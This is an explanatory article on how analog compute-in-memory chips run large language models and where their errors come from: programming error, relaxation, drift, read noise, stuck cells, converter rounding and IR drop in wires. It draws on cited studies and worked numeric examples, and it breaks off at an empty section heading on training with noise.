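# Noise in Analog Compute-in-Memory Chips Running Large Language Models: Where the Errors Come From and Why Heat Makes Them Worse

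## How an analog compute-in-memory chip runs a language model

An analog compute-in-memory (CIM) chip multiplies a neural network's weights by their inputs in the same memory that stores the weights. A conventional chip stores weights as bits and moves them to a processor each time it needs them. An analog CIM chip represents each weight as a physical quantity, usually the electrical conductance of a memory cell, which is how easily the cell passes current. A voltage across the cell represents the input, and the resulting current represents the product of the weight and the input. Many papers call this technique analog in-memory computing (AIMC).

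Engineers pursue analog compute-in-memory because it can save a lot of energy, but the results are less precise. No cell holds exactly the conductance it should, the circuits around the cells add their own errors, and both problems tend to get worse as the chip warms up. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, are an obvious use for these chips because most of their computation is multiplication by billions of fixed weights.

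### The cost of moving weights

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each token requires multiplying by nearly every weight in the model, and a conventional chip has to fetch those weights from memory first. *Memory Is All You Need* (Wolters, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, reports that traditional designs spend most of their energy moving data, orders of magnitude more than they spend on arithmetic, and that even powerful processors can spend more than 60% of their time waiting. Karfakis and Gupta (2026) point out in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* that the problem is worst when a chip serves only a few requests at once, because it then uses each fetched weight for only a few multiplications before fetching the next.

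A model with 7 billion weights at 8 bits each takes up about 7 gigabytes, and the chip has to read all of it from memory for every token. In *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2*, the analyst Jon Peddie (2026) calculates that a memory speed of 68 gigabytes per second limits the chip to roughly ten tokens per second, however fast the arithmetic. The chip in this example is analog, which shows that analog multiplication does not remove the bottleneck unless the weights also stay where they are.

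Whether all of a model's weights can stay in the arrays depends on the type of memory. Phase-change memory (PCM), resistive memory (RRAM) and flash keep their contents without power and are dense enough for each weight to have its own cell and stay there. SRAM, the fast memory inside ordinary processors, has larger cells, so designs that use it tend to load one part of the model after another into the same arrays. Karfakis and Gupta call the first arrangement fully weight-stationary and the second partially weight-stationary.

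Analog circuits use much less energy for the multiplication itself. Chen, Chen and Verma (2026), in *IMC-CLINIC*, cite an analog accelerator that performs 128 trillion operations per second per watt, against 5 trillion for digital multiply-and-add circuits in a comparable manufacturing process. That comparison leaves out much of a working system. For the whole EnCharge chip with its 68-gigabyte-per-second memory, Peddie divides the published speed by the published power and gets about 24 trillion operations per second per watt.

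### Multiplying with currents

The basic unit is the array, or crossbar, a grid of memory cells that multiplies one block of weights by a list of inputs. Each input drives a row, and each column produces an output. Ohm's law does the multiplication: a cell with conductance G under voltage V passes a current of G × V. Kirchhoff's current law does the addition, because the currents of all the cells on a column flow together into one wire. For column j,

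I_j = G_1j × V_1 + G_2j × V_2 + … + G_nj × V_n

This is one entry of a matrix-vector multiplication (MVM), and all the columns produce their entries at the same time. An array of 512 rows and 512 columns performs about 262,000 multiplications in one step. The phase-change chips that *3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026) lists for comparison take 133 to 256 nanoseconds for this step.

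Converters link the array to digital logic. A digital-to-analog converter (DAC) at each row turns a number into a signal, and an analog-to-digital converter (ADC) at the column turns the summed current back into a number. The DAC can hold the voltage steady and vary the length of the pulse, so that the total charge passing through the cell represents the product. The IBM and Micron chip that Narayanan and colleagues built splits an 8-bit input into several successive pulses, and its ADC counts how often the column current fills a small capacitor. EnCharge uses charge on capacitors instead of continuous current, but its design also computes the products in parallel and combines them into one shared sum.

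Because weights are often negative and conductance cannot be, designs usually store each weight in a pair of cells on two columns, one for positive values and one for negative, and subtract one column's current from the other's. Some designs instead use one cell and subtract a fixed offset. The IBM and Micron chip uses four cells per weight so that it can also handle negative inputs. Two of the four hold the weight, and the other two are set to the lowest conductance they can reach.

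Suppose a chip has to multiply the weights 0.5 and −0.2 by the inputs 1 and 0.5 and add the products. The correct answer is 0.5 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.4. If 25 microsiemens (µS) represents a weight of 1, the first weight needs 12.5 µS on the positive column and the second needs 5 µS on the negative one. The DAC sends the inputs as 0.1 V and 0.05 V. If the cells, when read, behave as if the weights were 0.53 and −0.21, the result is 0.425 instead of 0.4.

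| | Voltage | Conductance wanted | Current wanted | Conductance read | Current read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive column | 0.1 V | 12.5 µS | 1.25 µA | 13.25 µS | 1.325 µA |
| Negative column | 0.05 V | 5 µS | 0.25 µA | 5.25 µS | 0.2625 µA |
| Difference | | | 1.00 µA | | 1.0625 µA |
| Output | | | 0.400 | | 0.425 |

An output of 1 corresponds to 25 µS × 0.1 V = 2.5 µA, which gives the last row. The result is about 6% too high. The first cell's error adds 0.03 × 1 and the second's subtracts 0.01 × 0.5, leaving a total error of 0.025. A real column sums hundreds of such errors, and when they are independent, many of them cancel in the same way.

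The matrices in a language model are far larger than any array, so the designer cuts them into tiles. With arrays of 512 rows and 512 columns, a matrix with 3,072 inputs and 8,192 outputs needs a grid of 6 × 16 arrays, or 96 in total. Each array digitizes its own partial sums, and digital logic adds the six that belong to each output. Each output is therefore the sum of six values that the ADCs have already rounded.

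### Where error enters

Rahman and Qian (2026), in *Attention Under Attack*, a simulation study of language models on analog hardware, put the ways an array can go wrong into one equation:

y = ADC((W + ΔW) · DAC(x) + ε)

Here x is the input, W is the matrix of intended weights, and ΔW is the difference between those weights and the ones read from the cells. DAC and ADC represent the converters' rounding and clipping, and ε is noise added to the signal as it leaves the array. With perfect hardware, ΔW and ε are zero, the converters change nothing, and the equation reduces to y = Wx. Heat has no separate term because it acts through the others, by shifting the cells' conductances and the behavior of the surrounding circuits.

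For a single cell, write e_w for the error in the weight and e_x for the error in the input. The error in the product is then

(w + e_w)(x + e_x) − wx = x·e_w + w·e_x + e_w·e_x

The last term is usually tiny. The first term shows that the effect of weight error depends on the input, because the two are multiplied. A large input magnifies the errors of every cell on its row, while an input of zero cancels them. Output noise does not depend on the input.

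*Weight error*, ΔW, is any difference between the intended weight and the weight a cell actually provides, whether it comes from imprecise writing, fluctuation during reading, or slow change after writing. *Computation error* is the error that wires, converters and other circuits would add even if every cell were perfect. Rewriting the cells can reduce weight error but not computation error.

Errors also differ in whether they repeat. *Systematic error* stays the same under the same conditions, while *stochastic noise* changes from one read to the next. If the cells above give 0.53 and −0.21 at every read, the output is always 0.425. If the next read gives 0.48 and −0.20 instead, the output drops to 0.38, and a correction calculated from the first read won't fit the second. Averaging many reads removes stochastic noise but not systematic error. Calibration removes systematic error by measuring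 it and setting corrections for it, but it doesn't remove stochastic noise.

The usual kind of calibration, described in *Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025), finds one scale and one offset for each output. This works well when every cell on a column reads low by the same fraction, since a single multiplication then restores the answer, but it works badly when each cell errs in its own direction. For inputs of 1 and 0.5, scaling the example's output by 0.4/0.425 corrects it exactly. With the inputs swapped, the right answer is 0.05, but the array produces 0.055, and the same scaling gives 0.052.

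Programming error, the gap between a cell's target value and its actual value just after writing, is random when the cell is written but then repeats at every read. Büchel and colleagues call it static weight noise and list it among the errors that calibration cannot remove. Ordinary digital chips also round their numbers, sometimes to 4 bits, but that rounding error is known in advance and is the same on every copy of the chip, while analog errors differ from chip to chip and from hour to hour.

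### What a transformer computes

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of similar blocks. Each block has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network.

Attention lets a token draw on the tokens before it. The block multiplies the token vectors X by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value for each token:

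Q = X·W_Q,  K = X·W_K,  V = X·W_V

These three multiplications are the query, key and value *projections*. The model then compares the query of the current token with the keys of the earlier ones, and mixes their values according to the match:

attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(Q·Kᵀ / √d) · V

where d is the length of a key. The softmax function turns a list of scores into positive shares that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Scores of 2 and 1 become shares of 0.73 and 0.27. A fourth matrix, the output projection, processes the result. The feed-forward network then multiplies each token's vector by one weight matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies by another. Many recent models add a third matrix, called the gate.

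That makes seven weight matrices per block. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that Karfakis and Gupta tested in simulation, has 28 blocks and therefore 196 of these matrices. Every token passes through all the blocks in order, and each block takes the previous block's output as its input, including any errors.

*CHIPSMORE* (Chong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a design for LLM hardware, describes two phases of generation. In the *prefill* phase, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel. In the *decode* phase, it produces the answer token by token, and each new token needs the keys and values of all the earlier ones. To avoid recomputing them, the system stores them in the KV cache and reads the cache at every step. The cache grows with every token, while the weights stay fixed.

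### What goes on the arrays

The query, key, value and output projections and the feed-forward matrices usually run on analog arrays because their weights are fixed. The product Q·Kᵀ and the mixing of V use numbers computed while the model runs, so storing them in an array would mean writing cells continually. Karfakis and Gupta leave these products to digital circuits, along with the model's first and last layers. Büchel and colleagues also assume digital circuits for attention and the nonlinear functions, and keep the KV cache in 16-bit digital numbers.

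In this design, the arrays still do most of the arithmetic. Wolters and colleagues estimate that the fully connected layers, which have fixed weights, account for more than 95% of the computation in GPT-3 for a sequence of 2,048 tokens, and 97% in the older and smaller BERT-base. Attention takes up a larger share as the text gets longer, so the arrays can do a smaller share of the work when a chatbot reads a whole book.

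*ROMER* (2026), a paper on analog hardware for models that route each token to a few specialized sub-networks, describes a chip that also compares queries with keys in analog. The chip stores the cached keys and values in arrays as conductances and applies the query as the input voltage. This would expose the cache to the same errors as the weights. Chong and colleagues' more cautious simulated design pairs analog RRAM arrays with digital memory for the cache.

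Processing a token in one block therefore alternates between digital and analog hardware. Digital logic rounds the vector to about 8 bits, the analog arrays compute the query, key and value, and ADCs convert the results to digital. Digital units then calculate the attention weights and use them to mix the values. DACs convert the result back to analog for the output projection, and do the same with the input to each stage of the feed-forward network.

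### Who builds these chips, and what runs on them

The analog chips of 2026 are still far from running a large language model this way. The IBM and Micron device, among the newest and densest of them, bonds a logic die onto a wafer of 3D flash memory and holds 24 million weights. Narayanan and colleagues used it to run an image classifier with 11 million weights, which scored 95.96% on a ten-category test, against 96.39% in software, and 76.57% on a hundred-category test, against 79.8% in software. The chip did only the matrix multiplications, with software handling the rest. A language model with a billion weights would fill about forty such devices. Their table of other recent analog chips lists demonstrations of speech recognition, image classification, handwritten digit recognition and pose detection, but no large language model.

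The largest network in that table is an older speech model with 45 million weights, which Ambrogio, Narayanan and colleagues (2023) put onto more than 140 million phase-change devices in *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription*. Karfakis and Gupta cite a demonstration closer to language modeling, which ran ALBERT, a compact transformer that classifies text but does not generate it, on a 14-nanometer analog chip.

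Several companies aim at larger models. EnCharge AI announced its EN100 in May 2025, but Peddie found in November 2026 that the company had published no shipments, price or LLM benchmark. TetraMem has sent the design of its RRAM chip, the MLX300, to the factory. According to Peddie's *TetraMem 12nm analog chip* (2026), the MLX300 holds up to 64 million 4-bit weights and targets audio, vision and small language models; a billion-weight model would need about sixteen chips. Mythic, which computes in flash, promises its LLM product for 2027 in *Analog Era, Scaled Up*. Mythic's *Enterprise LLM Inference* advertises 1,300 times the energy efficiency of Nvidia's Blackwell processors but gives no measurements. Sagence AI has compared itself with Nvidia on the 70-billion-weight Llama 2, but Fierce Sensors reported that the comparison relied on the company's own simulation.

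Research on accuracy also relies on simulators. Büchel and colleagues measured noise characteristics on real analog hardware and applied them in software to two language models, the larger with over 3 billion weights. Karfakis and Gupta simulated language models with up to 14 billion weights, using models of PCM and RRAM cells. Rahman and Qian explain that few researchers have access to large analog systems.

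## Errors in the stored weights

Weight error starts when the chip writes a cell and usually grows afterward, even at a steady, moderate temperature. The size of the error depends on the type of memory and on how the cell stores its weight.

### What a cell stores

Phase-change memory stores a weight in the structure of a small piece of alloy, usually of germanium, antimony and tellurium. The alloy conducts well when its atoms form a regular crystal and badly when they are disordered, or amorphous. A short, strong RESET pulse melts the alloy next to one electrode, and the melted region cools too quickly to crystallize again. Weaker SET pulses let some of it recrystallize. A larger amorphous region in the current's path gives a lower conductance.

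A resistive memory cell has a thin oxide layer between two electrodes. Before first use, a high voltage pulls oxygen atoms out of place, leaving a filament of gaps, called oxygen vacancies, that conducts current. Later pulses, at lower voltages, move the vacancies. *All-in-One Analog AI Accelerator* (Falcone, Clerico and colleagues, 2025) describes IBM cells in which the filament has a radius of about 11 nanometers and meets a second oxide layer. A negative voltage spreads the vacancies outward in that layer, which lowers the conductance, and a positive voltage brings them back.

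Each flash cell is a transistor that stores charge on an extra gate, called the floating gate, which is surrounded by insulating material. Electrons on the floating gate raise the transistor's threshold voltage, the voltage at which it switches on, so a cell with more electrons there passes less current at the same read voltage.

### Writing and the error it leaves

A single pulse rarely produces the right conductance, because its effect varies between cells and from one pulse to the next in the same cell. *An RRAM compute-in-memory architecture for high energy-efficient processing of binary matrix-vector multiplication* (2025) reports a test of RRAM cells switched repeatedly between two states. The high-conductance state had a resistance of about 6 kilohms, with less than 2% variation. The low-conductance state had a resistance above 50 kilohms that varied over a range of about 40 kilohms.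 This wide variation in resistance has a much smaller effect on multiplication, which depends on conductance, the inverse of resistance. A range from 50 to 90 kilohms corresponds to 20 to 11 µS, compared with 167 µS in the high-conductance state.

Chips therefore write analog weights in a write-and-verify loop. The chip applies a pulse to a cell, reads its conductance and compares it with the target, then repeats until the conductance is within a tolerance or the attempts run out. Joshi, Le Gallo and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory*, used this method on phase-change cells with conductances of up to 25 µS. Their system averaged five reads of each cell, adjusted the next pulse in proportion to the remaining error, and accepted any cell within 0.25 µS of its target, with a limit of 55 attempts.

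About 25 seconds after writing, the conductances of cells with the same target had a standard deviation of up to 1.2 µS. The median standard deviation over 11 target levels was 0.94 µS, or 3.8% of the maximum conductance. This median is several times the tolerance, so most of the error either arose after the last check or came from noise in the check itself.

Programming a cell to a tighter tolerance takes more pulses. On an array of 32 RRAM cells, Falcone and colleagues needed about 11 pulses per cell for a tolerance of 2% of the target, with a standard deviation below 1 µS, and about 89 pulses for a tolerance of 0.2%, with a standard deviation below 0.1 µS. These figures come from the last check on each cell, so they don't include any later changes. Flash can also be tuned precisely. Merrikh Bayat, Guo and colleagues (2014), in *Redesigning Commercial Floating-Gate Memory for Analog Computing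 Applications*, modified a commercial flash array and set each cell's current to within about 1% over a range of almost three orders of magnitude.

The loop can be no more accurate than the read it relies on. *HARP* (2026) reports that in RRAM chips that run at low supply voltages, the largest error in the check comes from noise in the amplifiers and ADCs that measure the cell's current. Designers also size the ADC's range for the summed current of a whole column, so a single cell uses only a small part of it. In the phase-change chip that Antolini, Lico and colleagues (2026) tested in *High-Precision Close-to-Analog Programming of PCM Cells*, one cell fills 1/128 of the range, which leaves only three of the ADC's ten bits of magnitude to measure it.

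Antolini and colleagues got around the limit by reading each cell many times per check and adding the results. This works because the readings fluctuate; identical readings would add no new information. They could write 8 distinct nonzero levels with one read per check, 80 with five reads, and more than 18,000 with 2,400 reads. Writing took only about 6% longer even with 2,400 reads, since most of the time goes to setting up the circuits. They also wrote a matrix of 8-bit weights from SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million weights, and reached a precision of 7.56 bits with 16 reads per check.

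Write-and-verify removes most of the differences in how cells respond to pulses, but it cannot extend the range of conductances that a cell can reach. Fully crystalline cells differ in conductance, so the designer has to choose a maximum target conductance that nearly all of them can reach. In *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory*, Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues (2022) chose the value that 90% of the cells on the weakest core of IBM's chip could reach. Write-and-verify also does not correct differences in how cells behave after the last pulse.

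### The first seconds after writing

An RRAM cell begins to move away from its target as soon as the last pulse ends, because some of the vacancies settle into new positions once the voltage is gone. This is called relaxation. Wan, Kubendran and colleagues measured it in *Edge AI without Compromise* (2021) on NeuRRAM, a chip with 3 million RRAM cells, using cells with a maximum conductance of 30 or 40 µS. Write-and-verify took an average of 8.52 pulses per cell and brought 99% of the cells within tolerance. The conductances then shifted, mostly in less than a second, with a standard deviation of about 2.8 µS, a much larger error than the tolerance allowed.

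Further rounds of writing reduce this error. Wan and colleagues reread the whole array and rewrote the cells that had moved out of tolerance, so that more of them would settle near the target. After three rounds, the standard deviation was about 2 µS.

Waiting between a programming pulse and the read that checks the cell also helps. *A Fully Digital Relaxation-Aware Analog Programming Technique for HfOx RRAM Arrays* (2023) tested this on 64 RRAM cells with eight target levels. When the loop read each cell immediately after a pulse, only the lowest and highest levels were nearly unchanged 1,000 seconds later. When the loop waited before reading, four levels remained clearly separate.

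In *Experimental Investigation of Programmed State Stability in OxRAM Resistive Memories* (2018), up to 55% of the cells that had passed a check after SET pulses failed the same check one second later. A precision figure for RRAM therefore means little unless we know how long after writing it was measured. Wan and colleagues waited at least 30 minutes after writing the weights before they ran a neural network on their chip.

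### Drift

After the first second, an RRAM cell changes much more slowly, but a phase-change cell keeps losing conductance for years because its amorphous region becomes less conductive. The usual explanation is structural relaxation, in which atoms and bonds frozen in a random arrangement when the melted alloy cooled gradually shift toward a more stable one.

Researchers still disagree about this explanation. Structural relaxation needs heat, so it should be much slower in a very cold cell, as *Accelerating and Stopping Resistance Drift in Phase Change Memory Cells* (2020) points out. Yet the cells in *Resistance Drift in Ge2Sb2Te5 Phase Change Memory Line Cells at Low Temperatures* (2019) continued to drift at 125 kelvin (−148 °C), and light changed their resistance. Both results suggest that most of the drift comes from the behavior of electrons in the material.

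Whatever its cause, the drift follows a simple law:

G(t) = G(t0) × (t/t0)^(−ν)

Here G(t0) is the conductance at time t0 after writing, G(t) is the conductance at a later time t, and ν is the drift exponent. In the cells that Joshi and colleagues tested, ν averaged about 0.06. Because ν is higher for amorphous material than for crystalline material, it depends on the weight the cell stores.

If a cell holds 12.5 µS (the conductance for a weight of 0.5 in the earlier example) 25 seconds after writing, and ν = 0.06, it holds 12.5 × 40^(−0.06) = 10.0 µS after 1,000 seconds, 7.7 µS after a day and 5.4 µS after a year. Each tenfold increase in time removes about 13% of the remaining conductance, so the cell loses the same fraction between 25 and 250 seconds as between the first year and the tenth.

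In flash the current rises with time. Electrons slowly escape from the floating gate, which lowers the threshold voltage. Brazzini, Filippeschi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Impact of Retention Loss on Inference Accuracy*, stored currents between 0.4 and 80 nanoamperes in flash cells at room temperature and measured them again after 10, 30 and 60 days. They described the change with the formula

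log₁₀ I = m × log₁₀ I_P + q + χ

where I_P is the current just after writing and I the current later. The numbers m and q give the average change, and χ is a random amount that differs from cell to cell. If m differs from 1, small and large currents change by different factors. The cells that drifted more on average also varied more among themselves.

### Correcting drift with one factor

Phase-change cells all drift in the same direction, so a single number can correct much of the loss. In global drift compensation, the chip applies a fixed voltage to every row and measures the total current of some of the columns. It repeats this measurement from time to time while it is idle, and computes

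α = total current now / total current just after writing

Digital logic then divides every output of the array by α. The method does not require knowing the drift exponent or the elapsed time.

Joshi and colleagues tested global drift compensation on an image classifier with 361,722 weights, using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They wrote each weight to a pair of phase-change cells, read the cells at intervals over a day, and calculated the network's answers in software from those readings. Accuracy was 93.75% after 25 seconds. Without compensation, it fell to 10%, the same as guessing, within about 1,000 seconds. By the drift law, the average weight had lost only about a fifth of its value by then, but the network has more than 30 layers, and each layer further weakens the signal it receives from the one before. With compensation, accuracy stayed above 92.6% for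 the whole day.

It still declined slowly, because the cells drift at different rates. For example, two cells on one column might both hold 12.5 µS after 25 seconds but have drift exponents of 0.05 and 0.07. The table shows their drift and their corrected weights, which should both be 0.5.

| Time after writing | First cell | Second cell | Correction (1/α) | First weight, corrected | Second weight, corrected |
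|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 seconds | 12.50 µS | 12.50 µS | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1,000 seconds | 10.39 µS | 9.66 µS | 1.25 | 0.518 | 0.482 |
| 1 day | 8.32 µS | 7.07 µS | 1.63 | 0.541 | 0.459 |
| 1 year | 6.19 µS | 4.68 µS | 2.30 | 0.570 | 0.430 |

The correction restores the sum of the two weights, so the output is right whenever the two inputs are equal. If the first input is 1 and the second is 0, the output after a day is 0.541 instead of 0.5, and with the inputs swapped it is 0.459. No single factor can fix both cases, and the gap widens with time.

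Antolini and colleagues found that this shared loss can hide the benefit of careful writing. A day after writing, cells written with 2,400 reads per check multiplied hardly more accurately than cells written with one. When they used reference cells to track and correct for the average drift, the carefully written cells were 4.8% more accurate.

Flash also needs separate corrections for the average drift and the random variation around it. Brazzini and colleagues corrected the average drift by adjusting the read voltage. For the random variation, they recalculated the stored averages that a network uses to normalize each layer's outputs. Joshi and colleagues used the same technique to raise their one-day accuracy to 93.5%. Brazzini and colleagues then simulated the measured flash drift on an image classifier that scored 93.7% in software. After 60 days, its accuracy was 59.6% with the new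 averages alone and 91.4% with both corrections. A second classifier fell from 82.1% to 45.9% with the new averages alone and to 78.3% with both. Large language models generally normalize each token's vector separately and store no such averages, so they cannot use the second correction directly.

### Read noise

Two reads of the same cell give slightly different currents, even moments apart. Defects near the current's path capture and release electrons, and in phase-change and resistive cells small movements of atoms add to the variation. Falcone and colleagues give a read noise between 0.2% and 2% of the target conductance for RRAM cells like theirs.

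Slow fluctuations are stronger than fast ones. Engineers call this 1/f noise because its power is roughly proportional to 1/f, where f is the frequency. In the phase-change cells of Joshi and colleagues, the power followed 1/f^1.21, so fluctuations between 1 and 10 times per second contain about 1.6 times as much power as those between 10 and 100 times per second, and those between 0.1 and 1 times per second contain about 1.6 times as much again.

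Averaging a hundred quick reads cancels fluctuations that are faster than the whole series, but not slower ones. A cell that reads high for an hour will read high all hundred times. In a calculation that takes a second, such a slow fluctuation acts like a programming error. In the simulations of Joshi and colleagues, 1/f noise made the accuracy jump up and down from one measurement to the next, while unequal drift caused its steady decline.

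### Stuck cells

Some cells are stuck at one conductance and cannot be reprogrammed. According to *Resistive Neural Hardware Accelerators* (2021), too much current during a RESET pulse can leave an RRAM cell stuck at low conductance, and too much during a SET pulse can leave it stuck at high conductance. In phase-change cells, repeated melting can separate the elements of the alloy. In flash cells, the high voltages used for writing wear out the insulation.

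Good chips have few stuck cells. Joshi and colleagues brought 99.1% of the cells they wrote within tolerance, and Wan and colleagues 99%. On IBM's 64-core chip, more than 99% of the weight locations on 63 cores could reach both ends of the required range, as could 98.4% on the remaining core. Some of the failed cells may only have needed more attempts. Even so, a 1% failure rate means two or three failed cells in a column of 256.

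A cell that sticks at high conductance usually does more harm than one that sticks at low conductance, because most weights in a trained network are close to zero. If the weight should be 0.02 and the positive cell sticks at its maximum, the array multiplies by about 1 instead. If the cell sticks at its minimum, the error is only 0.02. Cells stuck at high conductance are also often rarer. The defect data in *Defects Mitigation in Resistive Crossbars for Analog Vector Matrix Multiplication* (2019) include about five times as many cells stuck at low conductance as at high.

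The effect of a stuck cell also depends on the other cell in its pair. Two cells stuck at the same conductance cancel and give a weight of zero. If one sticks high and the other low, the weight goes to its positive or negative limit. The circuit simulations in *Stuck-at Faults in ReRAM Neuromorphic Circuit Array* (2024) showed a large loss of accuracy in this second case.

### The precision of whole arrays

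Engineers often express the combined weight error as a number of bits. A 4-bit weight can take 16 values, and rounding to the nearest one leaves a typical error of about 4% of the largest weight. Joshi and colleagues measured a similar error, 3.8%, in their cells. Each bit removed doubles the error.

Le Gallo and colleagues measured this precision on IBM's chip, which has 64 cores with 256 × 256 weights each and four phase-change cells per weight, two for each sign. They wrote random weights to every core, multiplied them by 2,048 random inputs, and calculated which weights would best explain the outputs. The difference between those weights and the intended ones is the weight error, and the remaining error is mostly computation error. When they used one cell for each weight, weight error made up nearly all of the total, and the cores were about as precise as digital hardware with 3-bit weights.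 With up to two cells per weight, the precision was between 3 and 4 bits.

The error grew over time, even though the researchers rescaled each core's outputs, because the cells drifted at different rates. An image classifier with 1.9 million weights, trained to tolerate noisy weights, still scored 92.81% on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.67% in software. A simulation with only weight error and 8-bit rounding gave nearly the same accuracy as the chip, so errors in the stored weights were the main source of lost accuracy on this hardware.

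Projected phase-change memory, a newer cell design, reduces drift and read noise in the device itself and makes the cell less sensitive to temperature. Syed, Coccia and colleagues (2026), in *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads*, placed a liner of amorphous carbon about 3 nanometers thick alongside a phase-change layer of about 5 nanometers. The carbon conducts better than the amorphous alloy and worse than the crystalline alloy. During a read, current flows through the liner wherever the alloy is amorphous, so the conductance depends on the length of liner that the current passes through. The liner hardly drifts. During writing, current flows through the alloy and heats it as usual.

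In the most amorphous states, the drift exponents were up to 20 times lower than in a conventional cell with the same alloy. A version with a smaller electrode contact had a median exponent of 0.006. Under the drift law, a cell with that exponent would fall from 12.5 µS at 25 seconds to 11.9 µS after a day, while the average cell of Joshi and colleagues would fall to 7.7 µS. Read noise was four times lower relative to the signal. When Syed and colleagues multiplied a matrix by a vector on the array, the result had more than 5 bits of effective precision, compared with 3 to 4 bits on earlier chips.

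The improvement was smaller for cells close to fully crystalline, where little of the current passes through the liner. The liner also raises the lowest conductance a cell can reach. Syed and colleagues argue that this matters little, because the number of usable levels depends on the difference between the highest and lowest conductance and on the noise. Their array had only 80 cells, and they did not run a neural network on it.

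### How weight errors add up along a column

The effect of a weight error depends on whether the other cells in the column err in the same direction. Take a column of 256 weights, each with an input of 1. If each weight is wrong by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 0.05, many of the errors cancel. The variances add, and the output error has a standard deviation of

√256 × 0.05 = 16 × 0.05 = 0.8

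If every weight is too high by the same 0.05, nothing cancels, and the output error is

256 × 0.05 = 12.8

The shared error is 16 times larger than the combined independent errors. If the weights have a typical size of 0.3 and random signs, the correct output is typically about 16 × 0.3 = 4.8. The independent errors change it by about 17%, while the shared error is larger than the output. A single cell stuck at its maximum where the weight should be zero adds an error of 1, more than the independent errors of the whole column usually produce.

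Errors can also be partly shared. If the errors of any two cells have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the output error is

σ × √(n × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

where σ is the standard deviation of each weight error and n is the number of cells. With a correlation of only 0.01, the column in the example has an output error of 1.5, almost twice as much as with no correlation.

Some shared errors cancel without measurement or correction. If both cells of a pair gain 1 µS, the weight stays the same because the circuit subtracts one conductance from the other. Drift does not cancel because it removes a fraction of each conductance. A pair at 15 and 5 µS that loses 20% ends up at 12 and 4 µS, and the difference falls from 10 to 8 µS.

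Independent errors must be corrected separately in each cell, in practice by rewriting it. Designers can also spread each weight over more cells. Using two cells with independent errors doubles the signal but increases the error only by a factor of √2, which adds half a bit of precision. Le Gallo and colleagues gained about half a bit on IBM's 64-core chip by going from one cell per weight to two.

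## Errors in the computation

Even if every cell held exactly the right weight, an array would still give slightly wrong answers. The DACs round the inputs, the wires use up part of the voltage, the amplifiers distort the current, the ADCs round the result, and the random motion of electrons adds noise throughout. Most of these errors are systematic, but many change with the input, which makes them harder to correct than a constant gain error.

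### Converting the input

A DAC has a limited range and a limited number of levels. An 8-bit DAC that covers −10 to 10 has steps of about 0.08. It rounds each input in that range by up to 0.04 and clips an input of 15 to 10. Both errors are the same every time the input is the same. A wider range clips fewer inputs but makes the steps larger, which increases the rounding error.

Setting the input range of the digital-to-analog converter (DAC) is difficult for language models because a few of their inputs are far larger than the rest. In Qwen3-1.7B, Karfakis and Gupta found that the fixed token that opens every prompt produced a value of 17,616 at the input of one feed-forward matrix, while later tokens never went above 9.0. Their calibration method allows some clipping, but including this token still made the DAC's range 3.83 times as wide. They avoided the problem by computing the opening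 token digitally in advance, which works because it is the same in every prompt.

The current through a memory cell is not exactly proportional to the voltage. This nonlinearity does no harm when the DAC represents inputs by pulse length, since every pulse then has the same voltage magnitude, but this method makes the computation slower. In *Rapid yet accurate Tile-circuit and device modeling for Analog In-Memory Computing*, Luquin, Mackin and colleagues (2025) simulated an IBM phase-change design with 512 rows and 512 columns. Its 8-bit inputs have a sign, represented by the direction of the voltage, and 7 bits of magnitude, so the longest pulse lasts 127 nanoseconds. The circuit also has to wait before it starts measuring, because 512 rows switching on together push a burst of charge onto the column that takes time to settle.

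### Voltage lost in transistors and wires

The transistor that connects each cell to its row has a small resistance R, so it takes part of the voltage meant for the cell, and a larger part when the cell's conductance is higher. A cell with conductance G therefore behaves as if its conductance were G/(1 + GR). With R = 1 kilohm, a 25 µS cell acts like a 24.4 µS cell, which is 2.4% too low, while a 5 µS cell is only 0.5% too low. The error depends on the stored weight and repeats at every read. A write-and-verify loop that reads the cell through the same transistor should correct most of it, and the error made little difference in simulations by Luquin and colleagues.

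The wires cause a larger error. A current I through a wire with resistance R uses up a voltage of I × R, which engineers call IR drop. Take a column of 512 cells of 5 µS each, with 0.1 V on every row. Each cell passes 0.5 µA, and all the currents flow along the same wire to the ADC, where they add up to 256 µA. The end of the wire next to the ADC carries the whole current, and the far end carries the current of a single cell. If the wire has a resistance of 0.1 ohm between neighboring cells, the farthest cell loses

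0.1 Ω × 0.5 µA × (1 + 2 + … + 512) ≈ 6.6 mV

and works with 93.4 mV instead of 100 mV. The average loss over the column is about 4.4 mV, so the total current is about 4.4% too low. If only every other row is active, the wire carries half the current and the total is only about 2.2% too low. A correction that fits one input is therefore wrong for another. The loss also grows quickly with the size of the array: doubling the number of rows makes the loss at the farthest cell four times as large.

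IR drop is systematic, since the same weights and inputs always give the same error. But with pulse-length inputs, it changes during a single multiplication, because the current in the wire falls each time a pulse ends. The design that Luquin and colleagues studied reduces IR drop by letting the currents for positive and negative products flow in opposite directions, so they partly cancel inside the column and the wire carries less current.

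To measure what remained, they simulated the full circuit of one column with 200 random sets of weights and inputs. The standard deviation of the error was 2.54% of the standard deviation of the correct output. They then built a faster, approximate model of the column. This model gave an error of 2.31% with IR drop as the only circuit flaw and 2.51% with the transistors and the amplifier added, so IR drop caused most of the error. Read noise in the phase-change cells caused about as much error as IR drop. Together, the two gave a larger error than either alone but less than twice as large, as expected for independent errors.

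### Training with random noise and IR drop

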